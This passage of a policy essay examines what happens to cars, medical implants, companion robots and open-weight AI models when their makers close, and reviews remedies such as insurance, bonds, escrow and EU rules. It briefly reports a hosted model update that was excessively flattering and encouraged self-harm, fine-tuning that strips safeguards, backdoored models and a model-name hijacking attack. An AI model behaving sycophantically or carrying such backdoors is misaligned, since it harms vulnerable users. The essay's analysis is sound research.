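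American Lease needed the servers for its own fleet, so it had a commercial reason to keep the software working. The Fisker Owners Association, a non-profit that thousands of owners had joined, negotiated with American Lease to restore connected services to their cars too. Members also took on much of the work a manufacturer would normally do. They tracked down spare parts, worked out how some of the software functioned and helped each other find mechanics willing to work on unsupported cars.

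The average car in use in the US is more than 12 years old, but a shortage of parts will probably take many Fisker Oceans off the road sooner, so five to ten years is a more reasonable estimate of their remaining life. A solvent carmaker would normally need much less time to replace a faulty door handle.

### What the recall statute can recover

US law addresses some of this. Under 49 U.S.C. 30120A, added in 2012, a carmaker that files for Chapter 11 must still notify owners of safety defects and repair them. In any bankruptcy, these duties count as a claim by the US government against the company. The government can therefore demand that money go to the recall without waiting for thousands of owners to file small claims.

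The statute gives this claim the same priority as debts owed to the federal government, which "shall be paid first" when a debtor is insolvent under an older law, 31 U.S.C. 3713. The older law does not normally apply in bankruptcy cases, but Congress made an exception for recalls. The claim for repairs should therefore come before those of suppliers, landlords and other ordinary creditors.

"First" probably does not mean ahead of everyone. A lender with a valid claim on particular assets can usually take their value before unsecured creditors receive anything. Fisker's main secured lender said it was owed more than $180 million, far more than the unsold cars fetched. If such a lender's claim covers everything the company owns, there may be nothing left for the recall claim, even if it ranks above every ordinary creditor. The law is also not well settled on how the recall claim ranks against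 the costs of the bankruptcy itself, such as lawyers' fees.

The statute is therefore most useful before the court approves a plan, when the government can object and the company and its lenders want the case to finish. Fisker's retreat over labour costs shows that this pressure can work. If owners discover a defect in 2028, the company will already have distributed its assets, and no money will be left to pay the government's claim, even though it has priority.

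The statute does not pass the duty to anyone else at that point. NHTSA can warn owners and keep a recall on record, but it does not repair cars, and buying the unsold Oceans did not make American Lease responsible for those already sold. Owners can pay a mechanic or stop driving. If they do neither, the hazard remains for passengers and other road users, who did not choose to buy from a start-up.

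Embodied's customers had no comparable protection, because the statute covers only motor vehicles and their equipment. EU law requires updates for more kinds of connected product, but there too a company must be able to provide them.

### Second Sight: support ends, and the implant stays

The Argus II gave some artificial sight to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera mounted on glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which converted them into signals for 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patches of light that could help them find a doorway or notice a person in front of them. The device cost about $150,000. More than 350 people received Second Sight's retinal implants.

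Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant. It told patients that it would keep supporting them, but in March 2020 it ran short of money and laid off most of its staff. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris (IEEE Spectrum, 2022), describes the consequences.

The processor and glasses were the parts most likely to break. When Jeroen Perk, a user in the Netherlands, broke his processor in 2020, he lost his artificial sight and could not get a replacement from Second Sight. He found working equipment elsewhere, but that solution depends on a stock of old parts that shrinks with each replacement.

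Another patient, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan. An MRI is safe for someone with an Argus II only under particular conditions, and Doerr could not get the information he needed from the company. A device can therefore make medical care harder even while it works normally. Keeping an expert available to answer hospitals' questions would cost far less than making new processors, but an organisation would still have to employ that expert.

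In 2022 Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing drug-releasing implants. The combined company, Vivani Medical, moved the work on artificial sight into a subsidiary called Cortigent, which focused on the brain implant and a device for stroke recovery. The merger kept some of Second Sight's knowledge in use, as the fifth premise requires. But it did not bring the Argus II back into production, so the people whose experience had helped produce that knowledge gained little from the merger.

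The Argus II can provide sight for perhaps a few more years, until the equipment outside the body fails and no spare can be found. The electrodes may remain in the eye for decades, because removing them requires another operation, which has its own risks. Patients can therefore still need advice about the device after they stop using it.

Second Sight's problem began with the second premise, because patients had faults to report but hardly anyone to report them to. There was also no money for repairs. The fourth premise was never strong for the implanted part, because no software update can replace a broken electrode. Iterative deployment is a poor fit for such a device even when the maker is financially healthy, because early patients carry the first version in their bodies while later patients get the improved one.

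### What owners can repair

Owners can be better at repairing products than people expect. They have a stronger reason than any investor to keep a product working, and they don't need to profit from it. OpenMoxie and the Fisker Owners Association both did things that the makers had called impossible or could no longer afford. Owners may also be more open about faults, since they have no share price to protect and no sale to complete.

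In the earlier model, a community of owners is a slow successor to the developer that reaches only some of the abandoned products. It can lower the expected harm at almost no cost to the failed company, though probably not to what it would be if the developer never left.

Owners do best when a repair is easy to check and a mistake is easy to reverse. A mechanic can fit a new door handle to a Fisker Ocean and see at once whether the door opens. An amateur would find it much harder to show that a change to the motor-control software has not created a new danger at motorway speed, and almost nobody can repair an implant at home. With a language model that talks to children, a volunteer can easily confirm that it replies, but not that it will reply safely to a frightened child.

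The departing company also has to make it possible for others to keep the product running. Moxie's owners could do this because Embodied's engineers wrote a final update that let the robot connect to a different server, and released it while the old servers were still running. If the money had run out on the day the investor withdrew, the volunteers would have had a robot with no built-in way to connect to another server.

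The most serious limit is that volunteers do not reach every owner. Parents who can install a server and owners who join an association are likely to be better informed and better off than other buyers. Someone who bought an Ocean second-hand may never have heard of the association. Unlike a manufacturer, volunteers do not have a list of every buyer, and they have no duty to look for the people they have missed.

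## Open-weight models whose publishers have gone

Nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model, because anyone who has its trained parameters, or weights, can alter them and pass them on. The publisher cannot repair those copies even while it has money and staff, so its exit affects them less than the carmaker Fisker's exit affected its cars. The exit matters more to people who have not yet downloaded the model and to anyone who wants to report a fault.

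### What a publisher can maintain

Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). A repository is a folder of files with a recorded history. On its front page, the "model card", the publisher describes the model's training, uses and known limits. Maintaining a model means correcting the card, uploading safer versions, warning users about faults and deleting harmful files.

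All of that happens on the publisher's own page. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows the limits of this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. Even with the same money and engineers, OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

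A publisher can release a better version of a model but cannot guarantee that users will adopt it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Publishers have even less control over derived models. People often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and publish the result under their own name. The new model has its own weights, so correcting the original does not change it. Some people fine-tune models specifically to remove their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of such text models.

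Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by name, so if the publisher replaces the files, these programs may get the new ones the next time they load the model. The publisher's page therefore provides a limited way to update a model after release, as long as somebody trustworthy controls it.

### How much maintenance models get

The largest study of maintenance, now three years old, is *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023), which examined more than 380,000 models in November 2023. The median model had three commits (recorded changes to its repository, including the first upload), and 71% had fewer than five. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, which suggests that many publishers uploaded their files in one sitting and never came back. Only about 2.5% of commits corrected an error, and some of those errors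 were typos.

Castaño and colleagues sorted the models into two groups by activity and classed 83.5% as "low maintenance". That share depends partly on the choice to use two groups, and a model with few commits may not have needed more. The study does not report the share of models that nobody updated after release. That figure would be useful, but later research has mostly examined whether users can find corrections and whether they adopt them.

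Corrections are often hard to find. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) identified only about 550 models with labelled releases in a collection of 380,000. Without a label such as "version 1.2", a user may struggle to tell whether a downloaded copy includes a particular correction.

Some corrections also reach one website but not another. Developers often keep the training code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and the weights on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) studied 325 such model families in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*. Changes on GitHub took an average of about 16 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some improvements never appeared there. In the most common pattern, found in 39% of families, activity on the two sites barely overlapped, and work often continued on one site while the other was inactive.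 These figures are rough because the researchers compared the timing of changes without following individual fixes.

Users are slow to switch models even when a better one is available. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. Projects changed their AI models between consecutive releases about 14% of the time, a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. They also tended to keep old models when they added new ones. Even if a publisher released a safer model and publicized it well, the old one could still be running in other people's products years later.

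### How faults reach derived models

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced what happened to 16,977 models that a security database had flagged. The dangers included hidden backdoors and files that can run malicious code when a program loads them. About 22% of the flagged models appeared in the code of at least one public software project.

Other people had built 419 models from 136 of the flagged ones, and the database had also flagged 43 of those 419, or about 10%. The true share is probably higher. One popular model for classifying the sentiment of text had 24 derived models, most of which the scanner had not checked. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format, and the other 20 would keep the old one even if the original publisher replaced its own file.

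Fine-tuning an open-weight model can weaken its safety training even when nobody intends it to. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk, because organisations reuse fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training, and often without knowing exactly how the supplier made them. A good safety result for the original model is therefore weak evidence about models fine-tuned from it, and somebody has to test each one.

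Warning the owners of derived models requires finding them first. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2.75 million repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% named the family their model belonged to. Even among the most downloaded fifth, more than half did not name it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 publishers and 95 users and found that fewer than a third of either group traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Most of the people invited did not respond, and those who did may well care more about the subject than others do.

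Warnings can also disappear as people build new models from released ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models, found that model cards get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. It also found that licences tend to become more permissive. If a publisher describes a hazard in the model card and forbids a dangerous use in the licence, a user two generations later might not see either warning.

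### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best-known open model to have lost its publisher. Runway, a New York company, created it with funding from Stability AI in London and published it in October 2022. The two companies immediately disagreed over the right to publish it. According to the discussion page *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face received a takedown request in Stability AI's name, flagged the repository as having disputed rights, and asked both companies to explain themselves, preferably in public. Stability AI soon dropped the request, but it was already unclear which company would be responsible if the model turned out to have a problem.

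The model had learned from part of LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned images that a German non-profit, LAION, had gathered from the web. In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline. Nobody has shown how much those images contributed to what the model can do, since an image generator may be able to combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures. Whatever the cause, people were already using the model to produce abuse imagery, and Casper and colleagues write that modified open image models have become the most common tools for this.

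Both companies had other priorities by then. Stability AI was short of money. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024, several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left around the same time, and new investors rescued the company that June. Runway was in better financial health but had turned to generating video, so its exit was a change of business under the definition used here.

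Runway deleted the repository on 29 August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of models and code that had "not been actively maintained". That week, LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset, and Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution.

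Deleting the model did not make it unavailable. A volunteer account on Hugging Face soon offered a copy, last updated on 7 September 2024, nine days after the deletion. The page showed 2.36 million downloads in November 2025, down from 3.77 million when viewed earlier. The count can fall because it normally covers only the past month, and it greatly overstates the number of users because it includes repeated automatic downloads. Even so, a model with no publisher was still in heavy use more than a year later, and most of that use was presumably legitimate.

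Platforms that remove models on their own initiative have the same difficulty. In May 2025 Civitai, another sharing site, announced that it would ban models designed to recreate the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment processors. Its users organised an archive, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

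### What a fix could have meant

Deleting the files sooner would have helped somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from major platforms as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though determined ones can find another copy. The best time to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 was therefore soon after Thiel's report, before the publicity and the eventual deletion gave people a reason to save copies.

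At almost no cost, Runway could also have deleted the files but kept the page, with a notice explaining the problem and recommending a replacement. Instead, visitors got an error message. About a year later, a user named aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, took the missing page for a problem with their licence and asked for access. Another user directed them to the volunteer copy. The deletion also broke 3,038 references to the repository, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). Anyone who followed one of those links to learn about a model's parent would have found no warning.

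Runway could also have afforded to train a replacement on clean data. Mostaque had put the cost of training the original Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, a small sum for a company of Runway's size. But a replacement would only have helped if people used it. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, with a stricter filter on explicit training images, many users disliked the results and stayed with 1.5.

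The remaining options also fail because users can refuse them. Researchers have methods for making a model forget a concept, and a developer can supply a filter that blocks forbidden images, as Stable Diffusion's developers did. These measures protect users from seeing such images by accident, but they cannot protect children from someone who keeps the unedited weights and switches off the filter.

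In the earlier model, a developer's exit raises expected harm when the system remains in use for longer than a fix would have taken to arrive. For deliberate misuse of Stable Diffusion 1.5, no fix would ever have arrived, whether Runway stayed or left. Most of the irreversible harm came from the decision to publish the weights. Runway's neglect added a smaller part, which it might have prevented by promptly removing the weights and issuing a clear warning.

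### When somebody else takes the name

A publisher that deletes its account can also put people who still use its models at risk. Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's account name followed by the model's name. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that somebody else could register a deleted account's name and put a malicious model at the old address (SC Media, *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*). Programs that fetched the model by name would load the malicious one, and in some cases the attacker could run code on the machines involved.

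This makes the fourth premise of "ship, learn, fix" a risk to the user, because the channel that would have delivered the publisher's repair still works but is controlled by a stranger. An orphaned robot may get no updates, but software that relies on an orphaned model's name could get one from an attacker.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Hugging Face, and to Google and Microsoft, whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. Google began checking its catalogue for models whose publishers had gone. However, Unit 42 concluded in *Model Namespace Reuse* that "the core issue remains" for any organisation that fetches models by name alone. Many organisations probably do this. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in the code of 817 projects that used flagged models and found no sign of developers verifying where a model came from. These developers may be more careless than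 average, since every project used a model with a known security problem.

Developers can protect themselves by specifying an exact version of a model or keeping their own checked copy, but they then stop receiving genuine corrections automatically. Someone has to look for new versions and decide whether to trust them, and many small projects don't assign anyone to do this. A platform could remove most of the risk by permanently retiring the names of deleted accounts, with the minor drawback that later users couldn't take those names.

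### Whether an open model needs its publisher

Defenders of open release can answer much of this by pointing out that anyone with the weights can still test a model, patch it or retire it from their own products after its publisher has gone. Users of a hosted model lose access when its provider shuts it down. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 research papers that used closed models from major providers, and found that 34.3% included at least one model that its provider had shut down by June 2026. Other researchers can no longer repeat that part of the work on the original system, including any tests of its safety.

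Outsiders sometimes repair open-weight models. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of R1, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's agreement or help. Hugging Face runs an automated account that offers publishers copies of their models in a safer file format, and Castaño and colleagues found it among the platform's most frequent contributors. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a safety patch that a user can add to a fine-tuned model without retraining it.

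Volunteers mostly preserved Stable Diffusion 1.5 as it was. The account hosting the main copy listed a single team member and described its models as "legacy" and "deprecated". The copy is useful to people whose software depends on the old files, but it comes with no promise that anyone will work on the model. The automated conversions have a similar weakness, because they are proposed changes that a repository's owner normally has to accept, and they go unanswered if the owner has left.

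Outsiders also need more than the weights for some repairs. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organisation relying on someone else's open models may reach a "dead end" if the releases stop. It can keep fine-tuning the last version, but it cannot rebuild the model with different training data unless the developer published the data and the method. Models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Thiel could investigate Stable Diffusion's training images because LAION had published its list. If a similar problem exists in a model with secret training data, its publisher may be the only one able to find it.

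A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can report it privately and give the company time to act. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) notes that this practice is awkward for open models that nobody actively maintains, and suggests reporting to computer emergency response teams or other trusted groups instead. Such a team could warn known users, but many would be hard to identify because records of which models were derived from which are incomplete.

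The reply works better for faults that harm a model's user than for faults that harm other people. A hospital whose open model misreads drug doses wants a correction and will install one from any competent source, as Fisker owners did and as Moxie's families did with their volunteer-run server. Someone using a model to make abuse images or write malware does not want a correction, and can remove a patch as freely as others can add one. Outsiders can therefore replace the publisher for the first kind of fault, but neither they nor the publisher can do much about the second.

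### A four-month lead

Deliberate misuse matters more as open models become more capable. On an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The actual gap may be somewhat larger. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

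Even the longer estimates leave little time. When a company finds that its newest hosted model can do something dangerous, it can restrict the model that day. But within a year, and perhaps within a few months, someone may publish an open model with a similar ability that no one can restrict. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the costs at around $1,000. Firefox's developers can respond by delivering updates faster, but the publisher of GLM 5.3 cannot remove the ability from every copy of the model.

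For open-weight models, most of the learning therefore has to come before release. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer offers limited access before publishing the weights, and removing dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for later users to unlock. Removing data seems to work better for whole technical fields, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, than for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Both precautions take time, and a publisher trying to catch up with closed models has a commercial reason to keep them as short as possible.

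## Rules and funds meant to keep fixes coming after a firm closes

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but most other AI systems whose developers have closed or left could still be repaired if somebody had the money, the code and a reason to act. Governments have faced the same problem in mining, nuclear power and banking, where companies also fail before they have dealt with the problems they created. Their remedies show what might work for AI and where it would probably fail.

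### The judgment-proof problem

A court can award damages of any size, but victims cannot collect more than a company owns. The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens a company's reasons to be careful. Shavell calls a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay in full for the harm it may cause.

Suppose a firm worth $50 million has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $0.5 million. A $2 million safety programme that halved the risk would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs. But it would save the firm only $250,000, so a firm that looks only at its own losses will not buy it. Such a firm would also release a product that carried this risk and earned it $3 million, even though the expected harm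 is larger than the profit.

A negligence rule can give a firm more reason to pay for safety than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law demands. Suppose a cheaper programme costs $400,000 and also halves the risk. Under strict liability, it still saves the firm only $250,000 in expected liability, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule, if a court would accept the programme as sufficient care, it saves the firm $500,000, and the firm buys it. This advantage depends on courts knowing how much care is enough, which is hard to judge for a new technology.

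Such a firm is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover would be $5 million, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear.

Start-ups fit this theory imperfectly. A company with $50 million in the bank may hope to be worth billions, so it stands to lose far more than its cash in a serious accident. Its founders also have reputations to protect. But the hope fades as the money runs out, so the judgment-proof problem probably gets worse as an exit approaches. A victim's compensation depends on what the company owns when the claim arrives, which may be years after the release.

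Shavell considered several remedies and thought that their flaws argued for combining them.

### Compulsory insurance

If the firm in the example had to buy full cover, it would pay the $5 million premium and release the product only if it was worth that much. Whether it would also take more care depends on what its insurer can observe, a conclusion Shavell (2005) also reached in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. If the insurer can check for a safety device, it will charge less to firms that install one. But if it cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, it will charge them the same, and insurance can then lead firms to take less care. Shavell imagined an electric utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The utility might skip extra inspections that would not lower its premium, although it might have paid for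 them if its own $200 million had been at risk.

California applies this remedy to self-driving vehicles. A company that tests them on public roads must show that it can cover $5 million in damages through insurance, a surety bond or its own money. An injured person can therefore expect some compensation even if the company closes. The rule has not been seriously tested, because Cruise, which caused the best-known injury, had GM's financial backing. If a company like Starsky had caused the same injury with only the minimum cover, at least $3 million of a settlement as large as Cruise's might have gone unpaid. The minimum is also the same regardless of fleet size.

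Liability insurance pays injured people but does not normally pay engineers to make fixes. Many technology policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so the cover ends soon after a closed company stops paying premiums. People hurt by an orphaned system two years later would get nothing unless the company had bought an extension, known as tail cover.

Prepaid tail cover could give an insurer a reason to fund repairs as well as compensate people. An insurer that remained liable for a bankrupt carmaker's vehicles would have to pay claims caused by faults that nobody repaired. If a new door handle cost $200 to fit and prevented $300 of expected claims, the insurer would save money by paying for it. Fisker owners had no one to stand in for the carmaker. An insurer could fill that role, but only for repairs that cost less than the claims they prevent. It would also keep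 the claims records after the company closed, and could use them to warn any other developers it insured.

### Bonds posted in advance

Since 1977, US coal companies have had to post a bond before they dig. The bond must be large enough to pay for the regulator to restore the land if the company does not. The regulator releases the money in stages as the company does the work, and keeps some of it for at least five years after replanting, or ten in dry areas. A company gets its money back by restoring the land, so the bond also gives it an incentive to do the work.

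States have used forfeited bonds to restore many abandoned mines. The system has worked worst where regulators accepted promises instead of money. Wyoming let large coal companies "self-bond", or guarantee cleanup on their own financial strength. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, it had about $411 million in self-bonds in the state, and Wyoming settled for a priority claim of $61 million. The mines later got conventional bonds, but for a time the state had little protection if Alpha failed to restore them.

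Bonds from an outside company can also fail if too many fall due at once. After the operator ERP Environmental Fund abandoned its West Virginia mines in 2020, state officials warned that calling in all its bonds might bankrupt the insurer that had issued them. Bonds for AI developers would have the same weakness if a few insurers backed most developers and a fall in investment forced many developers to close at once.

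Nobody can price the repair of a software fault that hasn't been found, in the way a surveyor can estimate the cost of filling a pit. Some of the work a developer leaves behind is more predictable, such as running an update server, tracing owners, answering hospitals' questions about an implant, and writing a final version that works without the company. Fisker's bankruptcy gives a rough price for one of these items, because American Lease paid about $2.5 million for five years of access to the technology behind the cars' connected services. That is about $230 for each of the roughly 11,000 cars built, a small addition to the price of an electric SUV. This amount would not have covered replacement parts or labour, and the price of access may differ from the cost of running the service.

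### Funds the company cannot spend

US nuclear operators must show that they will be able to pay for dismantling their reactors. Most do this by building up a trust fund that they do not control, and they report its size to the regulator at least every two years. When the California utility PG&E filed for Chapter 11 in 2019, its creditors could not take the money set aside for its Diablo Canyon plant because the fund was separate. Several reactors, including Maine Yankee, have been dismantled largely with money collected from electricity customers.

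Nuclear decommissioning funds can still be too small. In 2009, after share prices had fallen, the US regulator asked the owners of 18 plants to explain apparent shortfalls. Britain's equivalent fund needed £5.1 billion from the government in 2020 and more afterwards. A reactor's owner also has decades of revenue to pay into its fund. A start-up that closes after three years would have paid in very little, so a fund for AI products would need most of its money at release, when a young company can least spare it.

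The benefit could still be large. In the earlier worked example, where fixes take 12 months on average and an orphaned system runs for 60 months, expected harm was 24h. If a fund kept the original engineers working at their usual pace for one year after the exit, expected harm would fall to about 15h. Two years would lower it to about 13h, close to the 12h expected if the developer never leaves. The early months of support reduce harm the most because most of the open faults get fixed then.

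Engineers still have to stay to make the fixes. A trust can pay their salaries, but it cannot stop a richer company from hiring them, as Disney may do with Character.AI's staff.

### Source-code escrow

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes ask the supplier to deposit its source code with a neutral company, called an escrow agent. The agent gives the customer the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Since 1988, US bankruptcy law has let customers keep using licensed technology and enforce related agreements, such as escrow, after a bankrupt supplier abandons the contract. A family buying a robot cannot negotiate these terms the way a large customer can.

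An escrow deposit may be out of date, or may lack the tools needed to turn the code into a working product. For an AI system, the deposit would have to include the model's weights, the safety tests, the incident records, and the digital keys that devices use to check that an update is genuine. Anyone holding those keys could change every copy, so the escrow agent would be an attractive target for hackers. Giving dozens of customers the weights of a dangerous model would also create the same problem as open-weight models.

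Escrow works better when someone is ready to use the deposit. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, requires the companies that run newer endings, such as .wed, to deposit their data regularly and provide a financial guarantee. If one of them fails, an emergency operator takes over, and the guarantee can pay for it. In December 2017 the British company Nominet took over .wed under this arrangement. Few people had registered .wed addresses, so this was a modest test, but the records, the money and a competent successor were all in place. The task was also fairly standard, since one domain operator can run another's system far more easily than one AI company can maintain a model it did not train.

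### Resolution plans

After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required very large banks to file plans, often called living wills, describing how they could fail without causing wider damage. A plan identifies the services that must continue, who would provide them, and what would get in the way. Regulators can reject a plan. In 2016 they found the plans of five of the eight largest US banks not credible, and later that year they restricted Wells Fargo's expansion because it had not corrected its plan.

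These reviews made banks find and remove obstacles while they were still healthy, but in a real crisis governments have often not followed the plans. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan in December 2022 and failed the following March, and the government guaranteed all its deposits. That same month, Swiss authorities chose not to carry out the plan for Credit Suisse and arranged for UBS to take it over.

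An AI developer's plan could answer more practical questions, such as which staff run the safety monitoring and whether anyone else could operate the update channel. Before Fisker sold its first car, a competent reviewer could have found out that another company could not simply take over the cars' connections. But a plan does not provide funding, and a US bank's plan does not bind a bankruptcy court.

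### What EU law requires

EU law has more provisions than US law for software whose maker has closed, but most of them preserve documents or give people warning rather than fund repairs.

Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to keep certain records, including technical documentation and papers on how it managed quality, available to national authorities for 10 years after release. Each member state must set rules for keeping these records available if a provider based there goes bankrupt or closes before the 10 years are up, so the result may vary by country. The article does not give access to users or to a company that wants to take over maintenance.

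The Act also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* sets out. The article has no provision for anyone to continue this work if the provider closes. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it should survive for 10 years, but the data collected under it is not on the list of records that must be kept. An authority might therefore inherit the plan but not what the company learned from carrying it out.

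These duties will have little effect for some time. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems released before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exempts many of the systems most likely to be orphaned, because abandoned systems are rarely redesigned. It could also discourage others from rescuing an old system, since a major redesign might bring it under the full rules. Companion chatbots are not a high-risk category in themselves, and cars mostly follow separate rules.

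The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring fixes. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027 to most software and connected devices. Manufacturers must deal with security weaknesses for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, and manufacturers must tell buyers when it ends. They must also keep each security update available for at least 10 years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later.

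Matching support to expected use is the right aim under the earlier model, but the Act does not require manufacturers to set aside money for the later years. A manufacturer that is closing and can no longer comply must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it stops operating. The Act sets no minimum notice period, so a few days might be enough. It recommends but does not require that manufacturers consider releasing their source code, and only when a support period ends.

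It also deals only with cybersecurity, which is one part of safety. A robot that gives a frightened child bad advice may have no security weakness. Cars and medical devices have their own rules, so it would not cover Fisker's Ocean or the Argus II.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, governs compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update and the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates.

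This gives a solvent company a good reason to keep repairing its products. That reason may disappear when the company closes or leaves the market, because a company that has shut down its update servers can argue that it no longer controls the products. A failing company might even reduce its future liability by giving up its ability to send fixes. It would still be liable for defects present at release, but it might have no assets left to pay victims.

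People injured by a product from a manufacturer outside the EU may be better placed to get compensation, because they can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A European family hurt by a bankrupt American company's robot might therefore find a solvent importer to sue, an option they wouldn't have if the company were European. In either case, they could claim against the maker of a defective component, which can include software, if that component caused the harm.

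Where the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, member states may, but need not, use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, although the European Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on whether such insurance is available. The directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, so it probably does not cover some open-weight models.

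### Proposals for AI developers

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to advanced AI is *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil. Weil points out that nobody can collect damages after a large enough disaster, because the courts may not be functioning or the harm may be more than any company or insurer could pay for. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller accidents that came close to something much worse.

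Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster from the same kind of fault. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 million. To make the developer account for that harm, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 1% chance of happening. A firm worth $50 million could not pay even a tenth of that. Weil therefore combines the proposal with strict liability and compulsory insurance, so that the developer pays for the risk through its premium before any accident happens.

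One objection is that such rules burden small firms, and Shavell's work supports it when a rule requires firms to hold assets instead of insurance. He described a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm, but whose expected harm was only about $100,000 because accidents were unlikely. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude companies that could easily pay the $100,000. Compulsory insurance avoids this because a company pays for the risk it creates and doesn't need enough assets to cover the worst case.

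Even an insurance requirement may favour incumbents. A company as rich as Google can cover many of its own losses, while a start-up has to buy a policy from an insurer that knows little about it and may overcharge. Supporters can answer that an uninsured start-up's costs are lower partly because the people it may injure bear some of the risk. That reply is fair if the premium reflects the real risk, but the objection is stronger if the premium mainly reflects how little the insurer knows. In that case, scaling the required cover to a model's abilities and number of users would be a sensible compromise.

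The hardest objection is that nobody can measure the risk. Insurers set prices from past claims, and a new kind of model has none. In 2025 several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from some ordinary business policies. If no insurer will sell cover, a rule requiring it becomes a ban. Some supporters would accept a ban on the most dangerous systems, because they think the public should not have to carry a risk that no insurer will cover. But an insurer might also refuse to cover a fairly safe system simply because it is new.

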